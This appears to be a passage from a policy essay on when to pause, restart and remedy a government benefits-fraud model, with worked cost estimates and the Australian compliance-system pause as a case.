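The benefits agency might choose claims to check at random instead. About 2,000 of its 50,000 claimants are not entitled to their payments, so 2,000 randomly chosen claims would include only about 80 invalid ones. Of the 2,000 claims the model flags, 1,600 are invalid. Simple rules, such as checking claims whose declared rent doesn't match the landlord's record, would probably do better than random selection but worse than the model.

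Random selection could also make wrong suspensions much more common. The agency's reviewers reverse only 30% of wrong flags. If they treated the 1,920 valid claims in the random sample the same way, they would wrongly suspend 1,344 people, nearly five times as many as with the model. They would probably be less suspicious of claims that no model had flagged, but the agency would have to test this. It could run one office without the model for a week each year, with planted test cases in the queue, and require specific evidence before any payment stops. It should do this before it needs the fallback, so that tired staff don't have to learn a new process on real claimants during a crisis.

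A system is easier to suspend when the default is to keep paying people. During the Australian pause, the department stopped cancelling benefits, so it didn't need another way of choosing whose to cancel. A tool that grants support is harder to replace. If Australia suspended its aged-care algorithms, which assessors can't override, someone would still have to decide how much help each older person received.

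### The price of false alarms

A trigger will sometimes stop a model that is working properly. The benefits agency recovers about 190,000 euros a month through correct suspensions, so a false alarm that stops suspensions for a month costs at most that much. The cost would be lower in practice, because the agency could recover some of the money later.

Suppose the agency uses a rise in successful appeals as its trigger, and the trigger gives one false alarm every four years. Suppose also that one serious fault occurs in those four years, the trigger detects it within two months, and the agency stops suspending payments a month later. The fault then affects 70 people instead of 443. The agency would eventually have had to stop and repair the model anyway, so the main extra cost of the trigger is the false alarm, which comes to about 510 euros for each wrong suspension avoided.

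Half of the agency's alarms would be false, but the trigger would still cost much less per wrong suspension avoided than raising the threshold for single parents, which costs about 4,900 euros. The trigger would cost more than that only if there were about ten false alarms for every real fault, or if the agency needed ten months to investigate one. Frequent false alarms would also annoy managers and give them a good excuse to loosen the trigger or ignore it. The agency should therefore begin with a measure it can reverse quickly, such as continuing to pay flagged claimants, and shut the system down completely only for confirmed faults.

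This calculation isn't possible for every system. The Dutch police never established how many burglaries their crime map prevented, so nobody can say how many more would happen in a month without it. It would be odd to treat this lack of evidence as a reason to keep a system running, because the systems of the agencies that had measured least would then be the hardest to suspend.

### Restarting and reopening past decisions

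After a suspension, somebody has to decide whether the model can run again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the Australian cancellations not resume until the head of the department was satisfied that the errors were fixed and future cancellations would be lawful. That leaves the decision with the person who ran the system while it was faulty. The department also commissioned an outside review, which did not support a restart. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) could give no assurance that the system worked as intended or followed the law.

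Deloitte's reasons also explain why repairing past decisions can take so long. The department had documented more than 370 rules in the software but had not consistently linked them to the law or policy behind them. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to find out how it had handled a person's case. Where the law required an official to use discretion, Deloitte found no records showing that anyone had.

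When the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, the department was reviewing the unlawful cancellations one by one, contacting the people affected and starting to pay compensation. For those still waiting, the effects of the fault had lasted well beyond the 27 months between the change in the law and the pause. The Ombudsman suggested that the agencies also consider remedies for large groups, which would be quicker than handling each case separately.

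The benefits agency would face the same problem after a 19-month fault. It would have made about 2,850 suspensions in that time, 443 of them wrong. One reviewer handling eight cases a day would need 356 working days to reopen all 2,850. Six reviewers could do it in about three months, if they had no other work.

If the agency has saved the original inputs and each version of the model, recalculating all 2,850 scores with the fault removed would be faster. The agency could immediately repay everyone the corrected model no longer flags, then have reviewers reopen the remaining cases. Some of the people it repays will not have been entitled to the money, and it can investigate them later.

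The agency should contact people itself, without asking them to apply. If it waited for appeals, it would miss about 220 of the 443, because only half of the people it wrongly suspends appeal.
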